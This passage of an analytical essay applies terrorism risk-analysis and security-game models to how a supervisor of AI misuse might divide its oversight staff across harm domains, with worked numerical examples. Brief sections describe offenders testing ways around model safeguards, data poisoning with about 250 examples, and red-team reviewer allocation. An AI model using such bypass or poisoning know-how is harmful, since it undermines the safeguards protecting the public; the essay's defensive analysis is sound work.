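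Officials had a stronger case against the alternatives. The committee had suggested models in which attackers choose whatever would do the most damage. The Department of Homeland Security objected that terrorists would not know which early choices led to the most deaths, since even the US government could not always predict that with elaborate simulations. A realistic model would need to include what terrorists *believe* each choice would achieve, and there is hardly any data on that. The committee accepted that its approach would give a conservative estimate of risk. A government that planned only for perfectly informed attackers might spend heavily on defending against attacks that nobody can carry out.

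### What became of the assessment

The Department of Homeland Security kept the assessment and revised it. In October 2008 it promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates, but left itself to decide which ones qualified (Department of Homeland Security, 2008). Between 2004 and early 2012 it spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012).

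Further editions of the bioterrorism assessment appeared in 2010 and 2016. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017) found that gaps in the assessment largely set the research agenda of the department's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Officials looked for facts about an agent that were very uncertain and greatly affected the estimated consequences, and the laboratory then studied them. Its results had updated the data on eight agents since 2010. The assessment's critics had less reason to dislike this use. Fixed probabilities do little harm here because how long a germ survives in sunlight, for example, does not depend on what a terrorist decides.

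In October 2019 the department merged several existing efforts into a programme called Probabilistic Analysis for National Threats, Hazards and Risks, or PANTHR. A few months later, according to AFCEA's *Planning for Surprise Permits DHS Pandemic Pivot*, its scientists turned from anthrax and plague to the coronavirus, and their data went into online calculators of how long the virus lasts on surfaces and in the air. The programme's name suggests that the department had not abandoned probabilities, but it is unclear whether PANTHR absorbed the bioterrorism ranking or still produces one.

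### Rankings that defeat or fulfil themselves

The dispute moved to the journal *Risk Analysis*. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled specialists for the department's rebuttal, helped write a 2010 article defending probabilistic methods. Gerald Brown, who had sat on the committee, wrote a reply with Cox.

Ezell and his colleagues defended expected damage by arguing that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, for attacks as much as for earthquakes or engine failures. The argument has some merit, since people forecast elections even though candidates read the polls, and an analyst with imperfect information about terrorists still knows something.

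Brown and Cox replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to forecasts. They imagined a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because he expects guards there, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he chooses the third. The ranking is now wrong, because the attacks at the top have no chance of happening. Another attacker, who has no idea what would work, attempts whatever the defender thinks most likely to succeed. His choice would make even a random ranking accurate.

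Both attackers need to know the ranking, so keeping it secret would help. But publishing an AI supervisor's scores would help outsiders spot political interference. One compromise is to publish the broad division of staff and give the detailed misuse scores to an auditor in confidence.

A secret ranking can still mislead the defender if attackers know things the defender does not. Ezell had written that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in their rejoinder that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. They also cited an American military programme that aimed to predict political crises with 80 percent accuracy. Its evaluators found that crude models, which mostly assumed the recent past would continue, came close to that target but would miss every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, a supervisor who forecasts that next month's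 misuse will look like this month's will usually be right but will miss the first attack of a new kind.

### Two plans and an attacker who can check

Brown and Cox illustrated the point about hidden knowledge with a numerical example. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Everyone knows that plan A has a 0.3 chance of success and plan B a 0.6 chance. Without defences, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut each toll to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding.

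If the attacker has to decide on these figures alone, he picks B. Guarding heavily against B then saves 900,000 lives whenever the attack succeeds, or

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

in expectation. Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000. Concentrating on B is better by 60,000 lives.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and he goes ahead. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, so he switches to A, which succeeds three times in ten. Guarding only against B still saves 540,000 lives, because it does nothing about A. Splitting the defence saves

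0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The better choice has changed even though the defender has learned nothing new. Its estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 are still correct, but they no longer describe the attacker's decision.

The advantage of splitting depends on how well the light defences work. In this example they save 800,000 lives in each successful attack. If they saved fewer than 750,000, guarding only against B would be better even against an attacker who can check.

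Concentrating oversight can also be right when the attacker does some research. Suppose his research moves the estimate for B to either 0.8 or 0.4, and the estimate for A to either 0.35 or 0.25. Even the lower estimate for B is above the higher estimate for A, so he chooses B whatever he learns. The defender can ignore research that cannot change the attacker's choice.

### Planning for a range

A defender usually does not know how much an attacker can find out. Brown and Cox therefore proposed working with every attack probability that is consistent with the defender's knowledge, and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. This is a form of robust optimisation. In their example, the probability that the attacker chooses A could be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what he can learn. The expected deaths that follow from their assumptions are:

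| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Guard heavily against B | Guard lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work (he picks A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding only against B could leave 342,000 expected deaths, while splitting never leaves more than 144,000, so a cautious defender splits. If the attacker knows nothing useful, however, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding only against B.

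Someone on Ezell's side could object that this gives up too easily on probability. Taking only the first two rows, suppose that the defender thinks there is a probability *q* that the attacker can check plan B. Splitting saves 36,000 more lives if he can and 60,000 fewer if he can't, so it is better when

36,000*q* > 60,000(1 − *q*)

or when *q* is above 0.625. A defender who can estimate *q* with some confidence does not need to plan for the worst case. So ordinary probabilities can cope with a well-informed attacker, provided that the analyst applies them to what the attacker might know and works out his choice from there. Brown and Cox themselves recommend modelling the attacker's decision in this way. They and Ezell differ most over what to do when nobody has a good basis for *q*, and in that situation the worst case seems the safer guide, as long as the range leaves out attackers who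 could not exist.

In the example, letting the attacker check both plans raises the chance of a successful attack from 60 to 72 percent. He no longer attacks when neither plan would work, so the chance of an attempt falls from certainty to 72 percent, but every attempt now succeeds. Brown and Cox's suggestion that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat therefore doesn't hold up.

### Misleading attack records

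Past attacks might seem a sounder basis than experts' guesses. Brown and Cox invented a set of records to show how they can mislead:

| Attackers | Successful attacks, type A | Successful attacks, type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with type B. Type A succeeds four times as often overall only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would therefore strengthen the defences against type A. If that pushes attackers towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

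Even a defender who had the full table should be careful with it, because the 91 percent figure comes from only 11 attacks and the elite attackers may have tried type B only when it was unusually easy. Data on AI incidents could easily be misleading in the same way. If skilled criminals prefer one company's model, break-ins that involve it will succeed more often, even if other models would serve the criminals just as well. A supervisor that records the offender's apparent skill for each incident has some chance of noticing this.

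### Probabilities for AI misuse

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the MIT-led survey both assign probabilities to AI harms that involve attackers. The survey at least included a scenario with mitigations, so its figures can change with the defences. But they do not show how attackers would adapt to any particular measure, which a supervisor needs to know before assigning staff.

A small event tree shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 60 percent of offenders use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers, and succeed 10 percent of the time. The other 40 percent use an open-weight model and succeed 8 percent of the time. The overall success rate is

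0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 9.2 percent

The developer then improves its safeguards, and success with the hosted model falls to 1 percent. If the offenders' choices stay fixed, the overall rate drops to 3.8 percent, a reduction of nearly three fifths. If everyone moves to the open-weight model, it drops only to 8 percent. The true figure is probably between the two, since some offenders will not bother to switch. A supervisor that relied on the fixed tree would report a great success and might move its staff to other work.

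Attackers can find out more beforehand in some harm domains than in others. A criminal can try a way around a model's safeguards and see at once whether it works. With an open-weight model, he can do this on his own computer, where no developer can watch. He can also often test malicious code on a copy of the target's software. Cyber attacks therefore resemble the version of Brown and Cox's example in which the attacker checks first, and a supervisor has good reason to spread its effort over several routes. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a model can't easily tell whether they are right without months of laboratory work, which costs money and may attract attention. Biological attacks are therefore closer to the version in which the attacker has to guess, so it may make sense to concentrate on the few most likely routes.

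AI could change this, because an offender might be able to use a model to find out which plans would fail. In the example, an attacker who could check plan B was more likely to succeed, although neither plan had improved. Evaluations of biological risk should therefore measure whether a model can find the flaws in a bad plan as well as write a good one.

A supervisor should also be careful about treating a test result as a fixed measure of vulnerability. Models can do better with more computing power, so a success rate means little without the computing budget used in the test. Reporting the rate at several budgets would give the supervisor a range that covers both amateur attackers and well-funded states.

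Event trees are still useful for misuse if the supervisor doesn't assign fixed probabilities to the attacker's choices. Writing out the steps from a request to a finished weapon shows where a safeguard could stop the process and which uncertain facts matter most. The laboratory at Fort Detrick used the bioterrorism assessment in roughly this way. The supervisor can then describe two or three plausible attackers who differ in skill, money and knowledge, and work out what each would do under each way of dividing the supervisor's staff. If the same division works best against all of them, the supervisor can stop refining its estimates of who the attackers are. Otherwise, it should look for a division that does tolerably well against each.

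## Spreading coverage when attackers pick the weakest point

In an *attacker-defender model*, a supervisor divides its capacity first, and an attacker then studies the defences and picks the best remaining target. The supervisor can choose a division without estimating how likely each attack is. It works out where the attacker would strike under each possible division, and chooses the one that leaves the attacker the least to gain.

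The simplest version needs two numbers for each harm domain. One is the loss, *v*, from an attack that nobody stops. The other is *coverage*, *c*, the probability that the supervisor catches an attack in time to prevent the loss. An attack on domain *i* then causes an expected loss of

*v*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ)

The supervisor has *C* units of coverage to share out, and the attacker strikes wherever the expected loss is largest.

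### Levelling the remaining losses

Suppose a supervisor treats AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, banks, universities and museums as four harm domains. A successful attack would cost £100 million at a hospital, £60 million at a bank, £40 million at a university and £10 million at a museum. The supervisor has 1.5 units of coverage, enough to protect one domain completely and another half the time.

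With no coverage anywhere, the attacker would choose hospitals, so coverage should go there first. Once hospitals have 0.4 units, their expected loss has fallen to £60 million, the same as for banks. The supervisor then has to protect both, because the attacker would switch to whichever was neglected. After 0.93 units in total, the expected loss at each is £40 million, and universities need coverage too. The last 0.57 units reduce the expected loss at each of the three to £29.0 million. Museums get nothing, since even an attack that was certain to succeed there would cost only £10 million.

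In general, the best plan brings every protected domain down to the same level, *w*:

*c*ᵢ = 1 − *w*/*v*ᵢ where *v*ᵢ is greater than *w*, and *c*ᵢ = 0 elsewhere

The supervisor finds *w* by making the coverage add up to the total:

(1 − *w*/100) + (1 − *w*/60) + (1 − *w*/40) = 1.5

This gives *w* = 29.0, with coverage of 0.71 for hospitals, 0.52 for banks and 0.27 for universities. To lower *w* further, the supervisor would need more coverage in all three domains, and it has none left to allocate.

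Of two other plans, one fully covers the domains with the largest possible losses first, and the other divides coverage in proportion to the possible loss. The last column of the table shows how each plan would do if the losses came from accidents that were equally likely in all four domains.

| Plan | Coverage (hospitals, banks, universities, museums) | Loss if an attacker chooses (£ million) | Average loss per accident (£ million) |
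|---|---|---|---|
| Level the losses | 0.71, 0.52, 0.27, 0 | 29.0 | 24.3 |
| Fill from the top | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Share in proportion | 0.71, 0.43, 0.29, 0.07 | 34.3 | 25.2 |

Filling from the top is the best plan against accidents but the worst against an attacker, who will go to the unprotected universities. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both problems for the case where each unit of resource reduces damage by a fixed amount. They found that a defender should concentrate resources where they do the most good when the threat is chance, but spread them to reduce damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an attacker. Neither solution matches the common practice of proportional sharing, which in the example puts some coverage on museums, which no attacker would choose, and leaves banks too exposed.

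Many harm domains contain both accidents and attacks. Powell (2007) included this case in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, with the example of public health, which faces both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. In the four-domain example, levelling remains the best plan until accidents make up about 65 percent of harmful events. Between 65 and 89 percent, the supervisor should cover hospitals completely and level banks and universities at £36 million. It should fill from the top only above 89 percent. A rough estimate of the mix is therefore often enough to choose a plan.

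The example also assumes that any specialist can work on any domain. Suppose instead that 0.9 of the 1.5 units comes from experts in hospital systems who cannot do anything else. The other 0.6 units can bring banks and universities down only to £33.6 million, so the attacker does more damage even though hospitals are safer. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) extended the mathematics to several kinds of resource that work better at some sites than at others. An AI supervisor with biologists, hackers and lawyers has this version of the problem.

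### Evidence that attackers move

Levelling makes sense only if attackers respond to defences. *Displacement*, the movement of attackers from a well-guarded target to a less guarded one, has a long history in terrorism. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler compared how often different kinds of attack occurred before and after governments introduced particular measures. After American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials elsewhere rose.

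The metal detectors may still have reduced the total harm, depending on how many attackers switched to other kinds of attack and how deadly those attacks were. But judging the detectors by the number of hijackings alone would mean overestimating their benefit.

No comparable series of figures seems to exist for AI misuse, and a developer that blocks offenders cannot see where they go next. The case for displacement in AI rests mainly on the analogy and on how easily users can switch models.

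Partial displacement can change the best plan. Suppose some attackers study the defences and adapt, while the others always target hospitals because the prize is biggest there. Levelling is best if at least four fifths of attackers adapt. If fewer do, the supervisor should cover hospitals completely, so that the inflexible attackers achieve nothing, and use the remaining capacity for levelling across banks and universities.

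### Domains that get no coverage

Leaving museums unprotected may be correct, but it is hard to defend in public. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) summarised a model she had built with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. She likewise concluded that when money is tight and targets differ widely in value, the best plan often leaves some unprotected, even if an attack on them would certainly succeed. She used this result to criticise the rule guaranteeing every American state at least 0.75 percent of federal preparedness grants, under which about 40 percent of the money was shared equally regardless of risk.

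In the four-domain example, guaranteeing museums a minimum of 0.1 units also raises the expected loss, from £29.0 million to £31.0 million. That increase is fairly small, and a supervisor that doubts its estimate for museums could reasonably accept it. Guaranteeing a minimum to each of twenty small domains would be harder to justify.

Spreading coverage stops being worthwhile when there are too many similar targets. Suppose an attacker will strike one target, an attack on an unprotected target always succeeds and causes £100 million in losses, and spending £1 million on a target halves the attacker's chance of success there. Protecting 30 equally attractive targets costs £30 million and saves £50 million in expected losses. Protecting 200 costs £200 million and still saves only £50 million, because there is only one attack. Protecting half of them saves nothing, since the attacker chooses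 from the other half. Bier called it "a hopeless task to defend large numbers of individual assets" and advised defenders to concentrate on the few that stand out. This supports Brundage's preference for checking a few dozen AI companies at most, provided the leading companies' models are much more useful to offenders than everyone else's.

An alternative is to use some capacity on measures that protect every target at once. Powell included border defence and intelligence work in his analysis for this reason. The equivalents in AI might be checks on who opens an account, or warnings between developers about known offenders. Suppose such checks use 0.3 of the supervisor's 1.5 units and stop some share of all attackers, whatever their target. The remaining 1.2 units level the three main domains at £34.8 million, so the checks are worthwhile if they stop more than one attacker in six.

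Attackers also have costs, such as preparation, the risk of prison and the other crimes they could have committed with the same effort. If the attacker gains what the victim loses and an attempt costs him the equivalent of £30 million, slightly more than 1.45 units of coverage would make every attack unprofitable. In Bier's model, the best amount of defence rises and then falls as the attacker's costs increase. Higher costs at first make deterrence achievable, but once an attack is barely worthwhile anyway, further defence prevents little.

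### When the attacker wants something else

The attacker in the example wants to do whatever harms the public most, but real offenders have their own aims. A fraudster wants money, and a terrorist may choose a famous building over a more important one. The defender usually doesn't know exactly what those aims are. Bier noted that defenders following earlier models would put nearly everything into protecting a few assets, and that uncertainty about attackers' aims is a good reason to hedge by protecting more of them. Intelligence about those aims may therefore be worth more than further protection.

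Differing aims can also make a domain too secure. Suppose a fraud costs £20 million, a hospital attack costs £100 million, and half of attempted hospital attacks succeed. The supervisor can't improve the hospitals' defences soon, but it can improve those against fraud. Half the attackers value the two prizes equally, and the other half value fraud three times as much.

| Chance that a fraud succeeds | What attackers choose | Expected loss (£ million) |
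|---|---|---|
| 60% | All choose fraud | 12 |
| 40% | Half choose fraud, half hospitals | 29 |
| 10% | All choose hospitals | 50 |

In this example, better protection against fraud has quadrupled the expected loss. Bier even suggested that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign of a successful strategy. No supervisor could decently leave people open to fraud to draw attackers away from hospitals, and few real fraudsters would switch to attacking hospitals. But the example gives a supervisor a reason to ask, before strengthening one domain, where the attackers would go next and whether to strengthen that domain first.

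The value of a target can also depend on how many people rely on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, considers an attacker who can strike either one financial target or a single AI model on which many automated agents run. With the paper's illustrative numbers, an attacker who wants profit switches to the shared model only once 36 agents depend on it, because the model is well defended and an attack would provoke a strong response. An attacker who wants disruption switches at five agents. Most recorded incidents come from people who want money, so they are weak evidence of what a disruptive attacker would choose. A supervisor that estimates losses from past incidents would probably put too little coverage on widely shared models.

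#### Several defenders

AI companies defend their own models, and the best defence for one company may not be best for the public. In Bier's model, separate defenders spend too much in total, since each gains by pushing attackers towards the others. She imagined a technology that makes buildings of more than 100 storeys invulnerable. If terrorists then attack buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the taller buildings are safer but the public hardly gains.

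Nagaraj and Lee reached the opposite conclusion, that separate institutions spend too little, because in their model a break-in at one institution spreads to others and each ignores the harm it passes on. Both results can hold for AI. Safeguards against misuse may push offenders to a rival's model, while fixing a flaw in shared software protects everyone. However, in Bier's model, defenders bear the losses themselves. When a criminal uses an AI model to rob a bank's customers, most of the harm falls on people with no connection to the developer, so developers seem unlikely to overspend on safeguards. A supervisor should pay most attention to protections that benefit outsiders, because companies have the least reason to provide them.

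### Random schedules at airports

Coverage of 0.71 could mean that an automatic filter catches 71 percent of attempts, or that a team watches the domain 71 percent of the time on a schedule outsiders cannot predict. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a schedule of protection, which may be random, and the attacker can observe how often each target is protected before choosing one.

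Suppose that a team catches every attack in the domain it is watching, and that the supervisor has one full-time team and one that works half the weeks. The following schedule for 100 weeks gives the coverage in the levelled plan:

| Domains watched | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Hospitals and banks | 23 |
| Hospitals and universities | 27 |
| Hospitals only | 21 |
| Banks only | 29 |

If the order is random, an attacker who knows these numbers still can't expect to cause more than £29 million in damage. If he also learns each week's roster, he can strike a domain that nobody is watching, and the average loss rises to £67 million. The supervisor can therefore publish how often it watches each domain, but must keep the roster secret.

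The police at Los Angeles International Airport used such a game, under the name ARMOR, to plan their security (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*). The Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard have used similar systems (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026, *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*). Practical limits complicate the schedules. For example, an air marshal who flies out has to get back, so the service cannot cover every combination of flights. An AI supervisor would have the same difficulty with a biology study that takes weeks to prepare, because it couldn't move the team to another domain on a randomly chosen day.

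These games usually assume a perfectly rational attacker, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that real attackers have limited resources for working out the best choice. The Coast Guard's system instead assumed quantal response, in which attackers are more likely to choose better targets but sometimes choose worse ones. If attackers barely respond to the differences between targets, their choices are close to random, and filling from the top does well again.

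The benefit of these systems is hard to measure because attacks on airports are so rare that nobody can count the ones that random patrols prevented. Kim and colleagues put the savings to the US government at over $100 million, based on retrospective benefit-cost studies from 2020. Such studies estimate what would have happened without the software, so the figure is weaker evidence than a measured fall in attacks. Milind Tambe, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop the systems. The deployments do show that security agencies can work with random schedules for years, which is useful for any supervisor that expects its managers to resist them.

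#### What the allocation gives away

In Bier's model, the defender prefers to make its allocation public because visible protection steers attackers away from the targets the defender values most. The model assumes attackers already know how much the defender values each target. If they don't, they can learn something about those values from the allocation.

Protecting a weak site reduces the loss from an attack there, but it may also reveal the weakness and make an attack more likely. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, found that when weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, secrecy generally matters more than reducing the loss, and the defender should allocate its resources as if it had not discovered the weakness. When weak sites are easier to improve, protecting them may be worth the risk.

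Suppose an AI supervisor learns of a reliable way around the safeguards against cyber misuse. If developers can close the gap within a week, the supervisor should move people to the problem at once. If nobody knows how to close it, a public hiring drive for cyber specialists could show attackers where to look. The supervisor can reduce this risk by not announcing changes it makes in response to a particular discovery.

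### Proposals for AI

The models for AI are still theory or proposals, and none of the works below describes a supervisor that has used one to divide its staff. Kim and colleagues come closest to the supervisor's problem, with a proposed security game for assigning a limited number of reviewers to domains such as coding, medicine and law before an AI model is released. The reviewers could be human experts or weaker AI models, with different costs and strengths. Coding errors may be frequent but do little harm, while medical errors may be rare but very harmful, so an hour of review reduces harm more in some domains than in others. The game produces a random plan of who reviews what, and the reviewers then try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their assigned domain.

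Kim and colleagues admit several problems. Nobody has a good way to set the losses so that the plan reflects rare disasters rather than average errors, and the losses shift as models and attackers change. Human experts, AI reviewers and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common framework for comparing them. Many tasks combine several domains, so it is unclear what should count as one target. There is also little data on how attackers choose targets.

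The "attacker" in the game can stand for a malicious person or just for uncertainty about where a model will fail. If there is no real attacker, levelling raises the average loss in the four-domain example from £20.0 million to £24.3 million. A supervisor may accept that extra loss for the sake of caution, but it should do so knowingly.

Their proposal for training data fits the theory better, because people do poison data deliberately. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that about 250 poisoned examples can be enough to corrupt a model, however much other data it learns from. If a developer checked a random 1 percent of the data, the chance of including at least one of the 250 would be

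1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

However, 1 percent of a modern training set is far more than people can read, and the poisoned examples can look harmless. The calculation shows that a random sample can include these examples, but reviewers still have to recognise them.

#### Finding weaknesses and repairing them

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) studied when repeated testing and repair are enough to protect an AI system. They proved that a defender eventually blocks every attack in a fixed list if testers always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, every repair works, and later updates do not undo earlier repairs.

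How long it takes to block every attack depends heavily on how much each repair covers. Suppose that 1,000 attacks work against a model and that testers try one at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack the testers found, the formula gives an average of about 7,500 rounds. If the attacks fall into 20 equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average falls to about 72 rounds. A supervisor can therefore gain more by insisting that developers fix the cause of a weakness than by hiring more testers.

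The guarantee weakens when new attacks keep appearing, for instance because models accept longer inputs. A developer may then eventually block every attack but still have a gap at any given moment. The condition about updates is also hard to meet, since further training can break safeguards that used to work.

In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan let the attacker decide how hard to search. The defender chooses how quickly it finds weaknesses, at a rate *m*, and how quickly it repairs them after a successful attack, at a rate *μ*. The chance of a successful attack is

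1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*)

where *θ* is larger when success is more valuable to the attacker or searching is easier and cheaper. Once *mμ* reaches *θ*, the attacker gives up. With their illustrative value of 4 for *θ* and both rates at 1, the chance is 50 percent. Doubling either rate reduces it to 29 percent, and doubling both deters the attack. Faster repair has the additional benefit of shortening the attacks that succeed. But deterrence can cost more than the harm it prevents, and then the defender does better to accept some attacks. Nobody has estimated these rates for a real AI system, so the model is a reason to measure repair times rather than a way of setting a budget.

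#### Detection or prevention

Another choice is between catching harmful actions and making them impossible. A bank can monitor an AI agent's payments, or it can deny the agent access to payments. Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection pushes attackers towards harms it cannot catch, especially irreversible ones. In their example, an attacker initially puts 14 percent of a fixed amount of effort into undetectable attacks. After the defender spends heavily on detection, the attacker puts nearly all of that effort into undetectable attacks, and the harm from them rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

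In the same example, however, the attacker's total return falls from about 1.08 to 0.40. Detection therefore still removes most of the harm, unless the undetectable kind is much worse per unit. The attacker in this example also cannot give up, though some real attackers would.

They also worked out how to split a budget *B* between *D* for detection and the rest for prevention. Total risk in their model is

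*b*e⁻ᴰ + *λ*(1 + *δD*)e^(−2(*B* − *D*))

where *b* is the ordinary harm that detection can reduce, *λ* is the attacker's capability, and *δ* is how strongly detection pushes him towards irreversible harm. All the money should go to prevention once *λ* reaches *b*e^(2*B*)/(2 + *δ*). If *b* and *δ* are both 1, the threshold is about 2.5 for a budget of 1 and 18.2 for a budget of 2, so a richer defender should keep paying for detection against much stronger attackers.

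This result follows largely from the assumptions. The formula gives detection no power to reduce irreversible harm, and it gives prevention twice the exponent. In practice, detection can sometimes stop an irreversible action, for example when a bank holds a large payment for a day before releasing it. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, though they classify such a delay as prevention. Their advice is sensible for actions that take effect immediately, where an alert would come too late. A supervisor should ask developers to block or delay those actions, and save its monitoring for harms that someone can still interrupt.

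### Testing the assumptions

The levelled plan depends on the estimated losses. If an attack on a university would do twice the estimated harm, the expected loss there also doubles, and an attacker who knows this will attack there. Errors in how the losses compare matter most, because an error that doubles every loss leaves the coverage unchanged. A supervisor can therefore use the rule knowing only roughly how the losses compare. Comparing harms as different as biological weapons and damaged elections is a value judgement.

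The plan is also designed for a single attack. If the attacker can strike two domains at once, levelling still has a lower expected loss than filling from the top (£58 million against £70 million). If he can strike three, levelling has the higher expected loss (£87 million against £80 million), because his choice of targets hardly matters any more. Nagaraj and Lee expect AI agents to make attacks on many targets at once much cheaper. If they are right, the best plan will move back towards protecting the domains where an attack would cost the most.

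Coverage is the hardest number to obtain. A team may watch hospitals 71 percent of the time, recognise 60 percent of the attacks it sees, and persuade a developer to act in time in half of those cases. The real coverage is then

0.71 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.21

and the expected loss at hospitals is £79 million, not £29 million. Staff numbers reveal little about any of these factors except the first, but a supervisor can stage mock attacks and count how many lead to effective action. It should be especially careful when it adds up the work of AI reviewers. Three reviewers that each miss 20 percent of attacks would together miss fewer than 1 percent if their mistakes were independent. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they could still miss 20 percent.

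The sharp contrast between attackers and accidents depends on coverage growing in proportion to staff. Suppose instead that each additional specialist catches a fixed share of whatever the others missed, so that *s* units of staff time reduce a loss of *v* to *v*e⁻ˢ. Against an attacker, the best plan still levels the remaining losses. Against equally likely accidents, each extra hour prevents the most harm where the remaining loss is largest, so the best plan is the same.

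## Deciding where one more week of effort does most

The next week of work should go where its *marginal value* is highest, meaning where one more unit of oversight capacity would reduce harm the most. This may not be where the remaining loss is largest, because specialists are seldom equally effective everywhere. A supervisor may face a huge harm that its staff can hardly reduce and a smaller one that they could halve by the summer.

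Suppose that a supervisor expects AI-assisted fraud to cost £100 million this year and AI-assisted attacks on hospitals to cost £40 million. Fraudsters run thousands of small schemes, so a week of work removes only about 1 percent of the remaining fraud losses. Hospitals use much the same software, so one repair protects many of them, and a week of work removes about 5 percent of the remaining losses. After *x* weeks on fraud and *y* weeks on hospitals, the remaining loss in millions of pounds is

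100e^(−0.01*x*) + 40e^(−0.05*y*)

The supervisor has 40 weeks to divide between fraud and hospitals. The first week on fraud would remove about £1 million of losses and the first week on hospitals about £2 million, so hospitals come first, although their total losses are less than half as large. Each week on hospitals removes less than the week before, because less is left to remove. After about 14 weeks, another week there would remove only £1 million, the same as a first week on fraud. From then on, fraud should get five weeks for every one that hospitals get, which keeps the benefit of another week equal in both. Fraud ends up with about 22 weeks and hospitals with about 18, and one more week on either would remove about £0.8 million.

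Under the rule of equal marginal value, a supervisor divides its time so that the final week spent on each domain that gets any time prevents the same amount of harm. If the final week on hospitals prevented more harm than the final week on fraud, the supervisor could prevent more harm overall by moving time from fraud to hospitals until the two were equal. A domain gets no time if even its first week would prevent less harm than a week spent elsewhere.

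| Plan | Weeks on fraud | Weeks on hospitals | Loss removed (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal value | 22 | 18 | 43.5 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 43.4 |
| In proportion to loss | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.3 |
| Everything on hospitals | 0 | 40 | 34.6 |
| Everything on fraud | 40 | 0 | 33.0 |

The best split also depends on the size of the budget. A supervisor with 14 weeks should spend none on fraud, while one with 200 weeks should spend about 155 on it. A small institute and a large regulator can therefore be right to set different priorities even if they agree on every estimate.

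In this example, spreading the weeks roughly across domains prevents almost as much harm as the best plan. Dividing them in proportion to each domain's loss prevents £1.2 million less harm than the best plan, while putting them all into one domain prevents at least about £9 million less. Any plan that gives hospitals between 10 and 28 weeks achieves at least 95 percent of the maximum reduction. If the supervisor spent two of its 40 weeks working out the ideal split, it would prevent about £1.6 million less harm, which is more than the £1.2 million it could gain over proportional sharing.

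Spreading effort also protects against misjudging how effective the work is. Suppose a week on hospitals removes 2 percent of the remaining loss, not the assumed 5. The 22 and 18 split then removes £31.8 million, compared with £33.3 million under the best possible plan. Putting everything on hospitals would remove only £22.0 million. The percentages are hard to know, and the MIT-led survey did not ask experts for them. A supervisor can estimate them roughly from its own records by counting the serious weaknesses a team found in its first and latest months and checking how many of them developers repaired.

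Some evidence from physical security suggests that early effort achieves the most. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) cites a study of shopping centres in which the cheapest measure, getting people to report suspicious packages, reduced the risk by 60 percent. Searching bags at the entrances cost much more and reduced the risk by 15 percent.

Governments often stray far from equal marginal value. A Cato Institute table of American safety rules lists a cost per life saved of $15.8 million for a rule on electrical equipment in coal mines and $155.6 billion for limits on two weedkillers in drinking water. These are averages over whole rules, so they do not show exactly what one more dollar would have achieved under each. But the gap of nearly ten thousand to one is too large for averaging to explain, and moving money from the second aim to the first would almost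 certainly have saved lives.

### When concentrating is better

The advice to spread effort depends on the first week in a domain being useful. Suppose the supervisor has to spend 15 weeks building a copy of a bank's payment system before it can learn anything about fraud. The best plan that includes fraud then removes £30.6 million of harm, less than the £34.6 million from working only on hospitals. If the copy took ten weeks or fewer to build, fraud would still be worth including. If the copy remains useful for several years, figures for a single year understate its value.

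Many evaluations produce little of value below some threshold of effort. One biologist without a laboratory may produce little that a developer would act on. A cyber test with a small computing budget may miss an ability entirely, so halving the budget can remove nearly all the test's value. The test can even do harm if the supervisor is reassured when it finds nothing. When money is short, it is better to drop some tests than to run them all with too few resources to work. The supervisor can then spread the remaining money across domains where small amounts of work, such as reading complaints, are still useful.

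### What a test is worth

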